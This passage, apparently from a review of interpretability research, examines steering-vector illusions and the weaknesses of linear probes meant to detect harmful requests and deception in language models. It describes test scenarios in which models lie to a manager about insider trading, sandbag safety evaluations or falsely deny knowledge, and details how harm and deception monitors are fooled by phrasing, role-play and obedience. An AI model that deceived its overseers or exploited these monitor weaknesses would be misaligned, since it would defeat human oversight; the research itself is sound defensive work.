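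Decodability is somewhat related to how reliably steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering vector. This separation is more relevant to steering than the accuracy of the best probe, which may use a different direction.

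### When an edit creates the effect it measures

Successful steering doesn't prove use either. A large push can move activations far outside their normal range, where later layers may respond in ways they never do on real inputs. Natural-size swaps avoid this problem, but a swap along a single direction can still activate a dormant direction, as happened in an earlier toy network. A dormant direction affects the output when it changes, but it doesn't normally vary.

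Makelov and colleagues show that such a swap can imitate the normal route exactly. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden entries:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero on every input, so x affects the output only through h₃. If we take an input with x = 1 and swap in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input with x = 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would have produced the same output, but this edit left h₃ unchanged. It changed the output because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs made h₂ nonzero.

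They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Previous work had traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which position the repeated name occupied, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little.

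Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the components along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

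| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| The part of that direction in the row space | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the direction seemed to account for almost half the effect, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues kept only the part in the row space of the output weights, which is the part that can affect the MLP's output. In the residual stream, the direction's effect held up in both checks, which is good evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

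Swapping the whole activation doesn't expose every such case. In the three-entry network, it changes the output to 5 because the swap includes h₃. The row-space check does expose this case. It removes h₁, leaving only h₂ to swap, and h₂ is zero for both inputs, so the output doesn't change.

The same mechanism may explain why a small change to a model's weights can overwrite a fact, even when the change is made in layers that don't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit could also work by switching on a dormant route.

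### Replies to the warning

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. The test could then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

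The three-entry network shows why the definition is hard to settle. A natural activation has a component of x/√2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the output gives that component a weight of √2, so it contributes x, the whole output. The rest of the activation, (x/2, −x/2, x), contributes −x + x = 0. Someone who started from these coordinates could say that the network represents x along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and that the other contributions cancel.

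Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about their toy example, but reply that in a real transformer such a description would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Their results also suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a direction of this kind, and they consider it implausible that all those MLPs carry the feature in two parts that cancel.

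Whether "illusion" is the right word matters less for the question of use. Swapping all the natural differences in the layer 8 MLP together doesn't weaken GPT-2's preference for the right name, so that preference hardly depends on them. The direction found there can control the answer, but the model doesn't normally use it to decide between the names.

### Random directions as a control

Some outputs change under almost any push. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with "unknown" shows why researchers need to compare a steering vector with random directions. They steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts, and compared the results with a random direction that had the same side effect on neutral text:

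| Outcome | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in abstentions on uncertain errors (points) | Towards "unknown" | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Rise in abstentions on uncertain errors (points) | Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Share of fixable errors that became correct | Towards "unknown" | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Share of fixable errors that became correct | Random | 6% | 6% | 9% |

An error counted as uncertain if the model seldom repeated the same wrong answer, and as fixable if at least one of five other attempts was right. The increase in abstentions is specific to the steering vector, but the random direction also corrected errors. Without that comparison, Llama's 11% correction rate might have looked like evidence that steering helped the model retrieve the facts. Each model made only 33 to 71 fixable errors, so the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

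A random direction matched to a vector's length is a weaker control than one matched to its side effect. The output responds strongly to few directions, so a random push of the same length usually has little effect. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length. Some of a vector's advantage over a length-matched control may therefore come from disturbing the model more in general.

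Comparing against random directions also can't reveal the problem in GPT-2's MLP. Distributed alignment search selects a direction for its effect, so that direction should beat a random one even if the model never normally uses it. The whole-activation and row-space swaps are needed to rule that out.

### Directions that steer but detect poorly

A direction can also control a behaviour while being a poor detector. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, the mean difference for truthfulness steered all three models better than the most accurate probe did, though it was much worse at telling true answers from false ones. Galeone and colleagues' refusal vector made Gemma refuse, but its AUROC for telling invented entities from real ones was only about 0.7. Liu cites a 2026 study by Nadaf as another example of steering without decodability.

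One reason is that other features, like the distractor in the earlier two-entry example, also vary along the direction. These features make the direction a worse detector, but pushing along it still changes the concept. A researcher who chose directions by AUROC alone would discard this one.

A dormant direction such as h₂ in the three-entry network also steers without detecting anything, because it never varies on natural inputs. When a vector steers well but detects at chance, the researcher has to check whether activations vary along it. If they do, and natural-size swaps along it change the behaviour, the network may be using a feature that background variation makes hard to detect. If they hardly vary, adding the vector has probably activated a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

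## Probes for harmful intent

A probe can check cheaply whether a language model has received a harmful request, because the model computes the activations anyway. To train one, researchers usually take harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary requests from another. They often say that the result detects "harmful intent", but at least five properties could separate the two datasets:

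| Request | Alarming words | Dangerous topic | Harmful action requested | Bad purpose | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake bread?" | No | No | No | No | No |
| A plain request for working malware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Yes | No | No | No | Rarely |
| A security analyst asks what a piece of malware does | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
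| A burglar asks how locks work | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A request for malware, disguised so that the model complies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most training data resembles the first two rows, where all five columns agree, so the labels can't determine which property the probe detects. The same problem arises with truth and compliance.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats the correct label for a request as a function of its text, the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has authorisation. A probe can use only what the text reveals about intent and context. If a burglar and a locksmith type the same words, the model computes the same activations, so any probe must give both the same score.

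### High accuracy on familiar data

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine trained on prompts from one harmful dataset and one harmless one, using the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

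The researchers then trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two harmful sets. These probes mostly failed on new harmful datasets, flagging 0% to 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of Dolly, a new harmless set.

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these failures. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma flagged 16.5% of HarmBench and 20.8% of Dolly. Every harmful prompt it missed scored below every harmless prompt it flagged, so it ranked at least 17% of harmful-harmless pairs (0.835 × 0.208) in the wrong order. Its AUROC on these two datasets, which doesn't depend on the threshold,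 is therefore at most 0.83.

A likely reason is that the two harmful training sets consist of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had partly learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on data similar to its training data but classify most of HarmBench as harmless.

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same splits. These classifiers use only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, yet their accuracy on the familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most combinations. The probes' high accuracy is therefore little evidence that they detect anything the model had computed about harm.

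### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

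GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, so that they kept their harmless meaning but lost the original phrasing. Most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set:

| Model | Source of prompts | Flagged after rewriting | Flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
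| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The false alarms on rewritten prompts are good evidence that these probes relied on something other than harm. The recovery is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model may connect such odd phrases with the originals, and a paraphrase would remove the oddness along with the phrasing. The paraphrases may also resemble the harmless training data. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would test this, because a probe that detects harm should still flag them.

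### Alarming words

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on the safe part of XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful.

A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests doesn't have to flag every prompt that contains an alarming word. Schwarz built mean-difference probes for five models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. At thresholds that caught 94% to 98% of new AdvBench requests, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the same XSTest prompts. The two studies differ in training data, layer, token positions and fitting method, and it isn't clear which of these explains the better result.

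Technical vocabulary is a harder case. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that score a conversation token by token for topics such as biological and chemical weapons. These probes raised false alarms on harmless expert discussions even when their training data included many such discussions. He, Sel and colleagues attribute this to the way the probes combine their scores, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, probes that required several stretches of text to score highly caught about 36% more harmful conversations than earlier probes of this kind.

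The same study has evidence that such probes don't depend on the visible spelling of words. After models learned to communicate in character-level ciphers, probes trained on the original models still detected harmful conversations with an AUROC of about 0.99. The probes must have relied on something the models recovered from the cipher, although that could still be the alarming words.

Probes can detect much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts before a model has done much processing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that a prompt's score along a harm direction rises from layer to layer, and interpreted the rise as the model gradually working out the prompt's intent. Yet a linear classifier on the embedding layer, before any attention,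 had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 79 to 85 out of 100 on eight benchmarks. Their method, which uses all layers, scored 85 to 89. Its advantage was larger on disguised requests for three of the four models, reaching 16 points for Llama, so later layers do seem to help when the wording hides the harm.

### What the failures show about the models

A probe can fail even when the model can recognize harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues show this by asking three of their models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of harmful prompts and at least 99.8% of harmless ones. These were the original prompts, which can also be sorted by word counts, but the models had no labelled examples from which to learn each dataset's phrasing.

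Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in probing rather than in the models' comprehension, and that shallow pattern-learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". The second claim goes too far. They tested probes on first and middle layers, logistic regression and a small neural network, and base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or refuse, and all of these variants failed in similar ways. But each probe still learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, so it could fit the labels using phrasing instead of harm, and changing the layer or classifier doesn't add the examples needed to separate the two.

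*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much better results with equally narrow training data. The study fitted a single direction in each of 12 small models, using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two harmful datasets not used for fitting, the average AUROC was 0.96 against Alpaca and about 0.98 against the misleading XSTest prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the direction detected about 80% of harmful requests across all the test data.

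This study chose a layer for each model using separate data, and it took the highest value of each activation entry across all token positions instead of reading the last token. It also removed final punctuation. Every AdvBench request ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request does, so a classifier that checks only for final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues' probes for these two datasets read the last token, so if the full stops were left in, the probes could have learned to detect little else, and the rewritten requests would still have ended with full stops. Full stops can't explain all of their results, because HarmBench requests have no final punctuation and the probes flagged their rewritten versions nearly as often.

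Training on many datasets reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, other attacks on models and ordinary prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left each test dataset out of training. Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time.

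*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks and concludes that the model contains safety-relevant information in "linearly separable form". But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors has 4,097. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the information is linearly separable, and even weaker evidence that the property they separate is harm.

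Asking the model to classify a prompt can also make a probe more reliable. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appended a short instruction to each prompt and read the activations at the end of the instruction. Asking for a label of "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets by 3 to 4 points for Llama and Gemma. Asking for an unexplained label of "A" or "B" worked about as well. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on mentioning harm in the instruction, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads a representation of harm.

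### Topic or request

Testing a probe on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic can show whether it detects harmful intent or only the topic. Schwarz built 450 such pairs with the help of language models and reviewed them by hand. In the main set of 70 pairs, the AUROC of the mean-difference probes fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, with the Llama probe flagging 69 of the 70.

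The probes did distinguish the requests to some extent. Within a pair, the harmful request got the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. We would expect this if the topic determines most of the score and the requested action adds a little. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 11 and 10 on one topic, and 5 and 4 on another. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but a threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless request that scores 10.

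Schwarz compared several classifiers on these 70 pairs:

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.54–0.57 |
| Mean-difference probe | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.70–0.86 |
| Logistic probe | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.80–0.89 |
| Covariance-corrected mean difference | About 3,000 requests in 43 categories | 0.95–0.97 |
| Logistic and nonlinear probes | Other same-topic pairs | 0.98–0.995 |
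| Word or character counts | Other same-topic pairs | 0.95–0.96 |

With the same narrow training data, the probes did far better than word counts, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary. When trained on same-topic pairs, both methods nearly solved the task, and when Schwarz combined the activations with the text, they gave no measurable improvement over the text alone. The pairs seem to contain wording that reveals which request is harmful, and an automated judge found that only 72% of them had similar framing.

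The corrected mean-difference probe is more informative because it was trained without same-topic pairs. It ranked the harmful request higher in all 70 pairs for each of the three models tested. With a threshold fixed in advance, however, it still flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless requests in those pairs. The corrected probe used a larger training set, a different layer and a different way of combining tokens, so it is hard to tell which change helped. A text-only classifier trained on the same 43 categories would show how much of the result depends on the model.

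Training on harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones is probably the most practical remedy. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied the related problem of instructions that attackers hide in documents a model reads, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. The same change also improved a filter that uses only the text, so lower false-alarm rates alone don't show that a probe has begun to detect the model's own assessment.

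### Harmfulness and refusal

Many probes for harmful intent can't be detecting only an upcoming refusal, even though chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer included versions of the models that other developers had modified to stop refusing, and the AUROC differed from that of the ordinary chat versions by at most 0.003. Wang and colleagues' probes also separated familiar datasets almost perfectly in base models.

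Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested models on harmful and harmless requests, with both refused and accepted examples of each. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which also contains formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Activations at both positions can depend on the entire instruction.

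When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that a model refused showed the same switch. So even with identical training prompts, a probe trained at the end of the instruction would mostly detect harmfulness, and one trained at the end of the prompt would mostly detect whether the model was about to refuse. This may be one reason why Fomin's probe for Llama correctly classified 43% of HarmBench at the end of the user's message and 65% at the end of the prompt.

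Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions affect different behaviour. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. But when they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first of these results is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because a push towards refusing should not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker because "refusal" in this test just meant answering "No", as the authors confirmed in reply to a reader's comment on their post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The refusal direction may promote words like "No" so strongly that the answer can't show whether the model's judgment changed.

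The post also reports that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk more than refusal directions do, so the harmfulness direction may itself encode a good deal about topic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for other refusals, such as when a model lacks an ability.

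*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended this work to four newer models. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the harmfulness direction and the later refusal direction had a cosine of 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees. With both directions taken from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.98. Reblitz-Richardson calls that figure close to tautological because the two directions come from largely the same comparisons between prompts. The angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence until we know which prompts and positions produced it.

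Llorente-Saguer found a similar dependence in four small chat models. A direction extracted from activations at the end of the prompt and one extracted from all token positions combined were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, yet each also detected harmful requests well when applied to the other's activations. Removing the first direction barely affected detection with the second. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to how researchers extract the activations rather than "a unique computational feature".

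In the four-model study, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with pushes of matched size and a random direction as a control, pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed no judgments and moved the answers towards "safe". The study's causal evidence from steering therefore comes from one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

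A swapping experiment gives more direct evidence about what refusal depends on. Using 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the activations and measured the change in the model's internal refusal signal. Swapping only the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect of a full swap. Swapping 16 directions that carry moral content reproduced 24%, although the same swap reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgment. Harmfulness therefore influences the refusal signal in OLMo-3, but most of the effect came from other parts of the activations. The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so the experiment is better evidence about the signal than about actual refusals.

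### What present probes read

Researchers have shown that current probes respond to a prompt's phrasing, source and topic, and that some also respond to alarming words. Probes at the end of the prompt can detect that the model is about to refuse. There is decent evidence that some probes detect the harmful request itself, but none separates it cleanly from topic at a fixed threshold. This evidence comes mainly from Zhao and colleagues' four combinations and the corrected probe's ranking of same-topic pairs. No one has shown that a probe detects the user's purpose beyond what the text reveals, so "harmful intent" is a misleading name for what these probes detect.

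## Probes for deception

Developers want to know when a language model is misleading them, and a probe might reveal this even when the answer looks innocent. Researchers have trained many such probes and call them truth, lie or deception detectors, but falsehoods, lies and deception are different.

A falsehood is an untrue statement, while a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. A model that has learned the wrong year for a battle states a falsehood when it gives that year, but it isn't lying. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something false. A shopping assistant can deceive a customer without saying anything false by mentioning only a product's good reviews. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) call deception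 strategic when a system deceives systematically to bring about some outcome.

A falsehood probe has to track whether a statement is true, which it can do only where the activations contain the relevant facts. A lie probe has to track whether the statement conflicts with the model's belief, so it must give the same sentence different scores depending on what the model believes. A deception probe has to track the intended effect of the model's words on the listener. In most experiments, the model believes the right answer but gives a wrong one under a prompt that encourages it to mislead, so the same labels fit all three properties and several others.

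### Training on instructed dishonesty

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They gave a model each factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. They then trained logistic regression on the activations at all but the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe usually couldn't use whether the statement turned out to be true.

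The test scenarios were much richer. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. In others, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation or plays a character with a reason to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the AUROCs as above 0.96.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in the role-play scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work for *Did you lie?* and found an error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been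 low enough to flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that probes of this kind often flag harmless fiction and role-play. This is unsurprising because the two versions of each training statement have identical words and differ only in the instruction, so a probe that detects "the model is playing a dishonest character" fits the labels perfectly. The probe's success on insider trading shows that it detects something broader than the wording of the training instruction, but this could be any property the scenarios share.

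### Role-play under the same system prompt

Researchers can use role-play to test what these probes track. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a persona.

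The study tested eight probes from earlier work, plus a version of one of them, a truth probe, adapted to chat. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of these nine probes ranked most of the assistant's true answers above the personas' false ones, although the original truth probe reached only 0.628. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The study therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. A flat-earther prompt, for example, came before both the true answer and the false one.

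This reduced some AUROCs to below chance. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The Did-You-Lie probe from *Did you lie?* fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when the model is asked whether it has just lied. When both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991. So the problem isn't simply that the model was made to give an answer it wouldn't have written in that context.

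Von Klinski and colleagues then built three tests in which truth goes against another property:

- **Likelihood.** The model takes part in a quiz that rewards wrong answers. After many rounds, it gives the wrong answer to the next question a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts the persona without breaking any instruction.
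- **Compliance.** The system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and a wrong one as [11], so the true answer always disobeys.

These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones:

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
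| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instruction-conflicting answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

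DolusChat is a set of about 130,000 responses that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.032 on the compliance test, so in about 97% of pairs it rated a wrong answer in the correct brackets as more truthful than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. Seven of the other eight probes also scored below chance. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked the original persona answers mostly in reverse (0.196), so its high score here is weak evidence that it works.

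These results are strong evidence that the probes respond to obedience, but weaker evidence that obedience explains the failures under persona prompts. The DolusChat probe did worst of all on compliance, yet it was the best of the earlier probes when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may also affect the activations differently.

### Adding answers that conflict with the instruction

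The training data for the last probe in the table solves the compliance problem. Von Klinski and colleagues started with true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with their negations. They then added questions where the model is instructed, in the system prompt, to give the wrong answer. In one example, the model must always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. In other questions "No" is the honest answer and "Yes" the deceptive one, so the probe can't rely on the word alone.

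These examples fill the two empty cells in the earlier table of truth and compliance with false answers that obey and true answers that disobey. They also separate truth from likelihood, because the model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the false answer that obeys.

By adding one change at a time, von Klinski and colleagues show what each contributes:

| Version of the probe | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
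|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction-conflicting answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on personas came from reading a different token, while the compliance result changed only when the new examples were added. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained to ignore obedience should do well on a test of obedience. But the probe did learn something more general than its examples, since the training conflicts were about yes-or-no answers and the test was about brackets and sums.

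The result also depends on what counts as the model's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as what the model consistently says when acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason. If we used the persona's belief instead, every label in the shared-prompt test would flip, and the AUROC would change from 0.976 to 0.024.

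Von Klinski and colleagues also discarded questions that the ordinary assistant answered wrongly. The assistant's beliefs therefore match the truth on every test question, and the test can't show which of the two the probe tracks. Testing the probe on questions where the model is sincerely mistaken would distinguish them.

The new probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 on two other models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, though on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard when both answers followed the persona prompt. The DolusChat probe did slightly better than the new probe on Gemma 3 in the shared-prompt test (0.934). It also scored 0.989 for compliance on Gemma 3, compared with 0.032 on Llama, so the same training data can produce a nearly perfect probe in one model and an inverted one in another.

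On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe separated the original answers perfectly and scored at least 0.990 on all three tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Likelihood, persona belief and compliance, at least as these tests measure them, can't explain that failure. A model playing a flat-earther may treat "The Earth is round" as a lie when asked about it, while Nora's privately held belief may be too weak a role to have the same effect. This explanation is a guess, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude only that other confounders probably remain.

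### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Wording is another likely confounder. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies that language models generated, includes cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested ordinary logistic probes on these denials in a Mistral model and found AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14 at two depths. Probes trained on part of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.94 and 0.95.

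The high scores may not reflect lie detection either. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored every denial as more honest than every other reply would have an AUROC of 0.084, close to the 0.12 of the benchmark's own probe for Llama. The benchmark's probe may therefore have failed because it treated "I do not know" as honest.

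To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Llama's data contains 78 of these lies and 112 of these honest replies. The team first tried persona directions, which are differences between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive and honest characters. At the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, the three main persona directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions did, but one of the three did separate them in Mistral.

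They also built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. It is better evidence of access to the model's knowledge than anything based on differently worded replies. But the direction detects whether the model knows the answer, and knowing the answer makes a reply a lie only when the reply is a denial. Activations would presumably shift the same way when a model truthfully says it knows.

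These results do not yet provide a practical way to flag deception. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they evaluated this way caught half of the lies in any model.

### Different probes for different kinds of deception

A single probe may be inadequate if a model represents deception in several ways. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. Across ten datasets, the probe trained with the standard instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

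That last figure is somewhat too high, because the choice of probe used the test results. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. On synthetic examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases. Many of the probes also gave highly correlated scores, so 16 kinds of instruction don't imply 16 separate directions.

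In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of factual statements for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive instead of particular content, but the result doesn't establish this. Both versions of every training statement contain the same words, so content can't distinguish the classes. The instructions should therefore matter most whether the probes detect intent, obedience or the character the model is playing.

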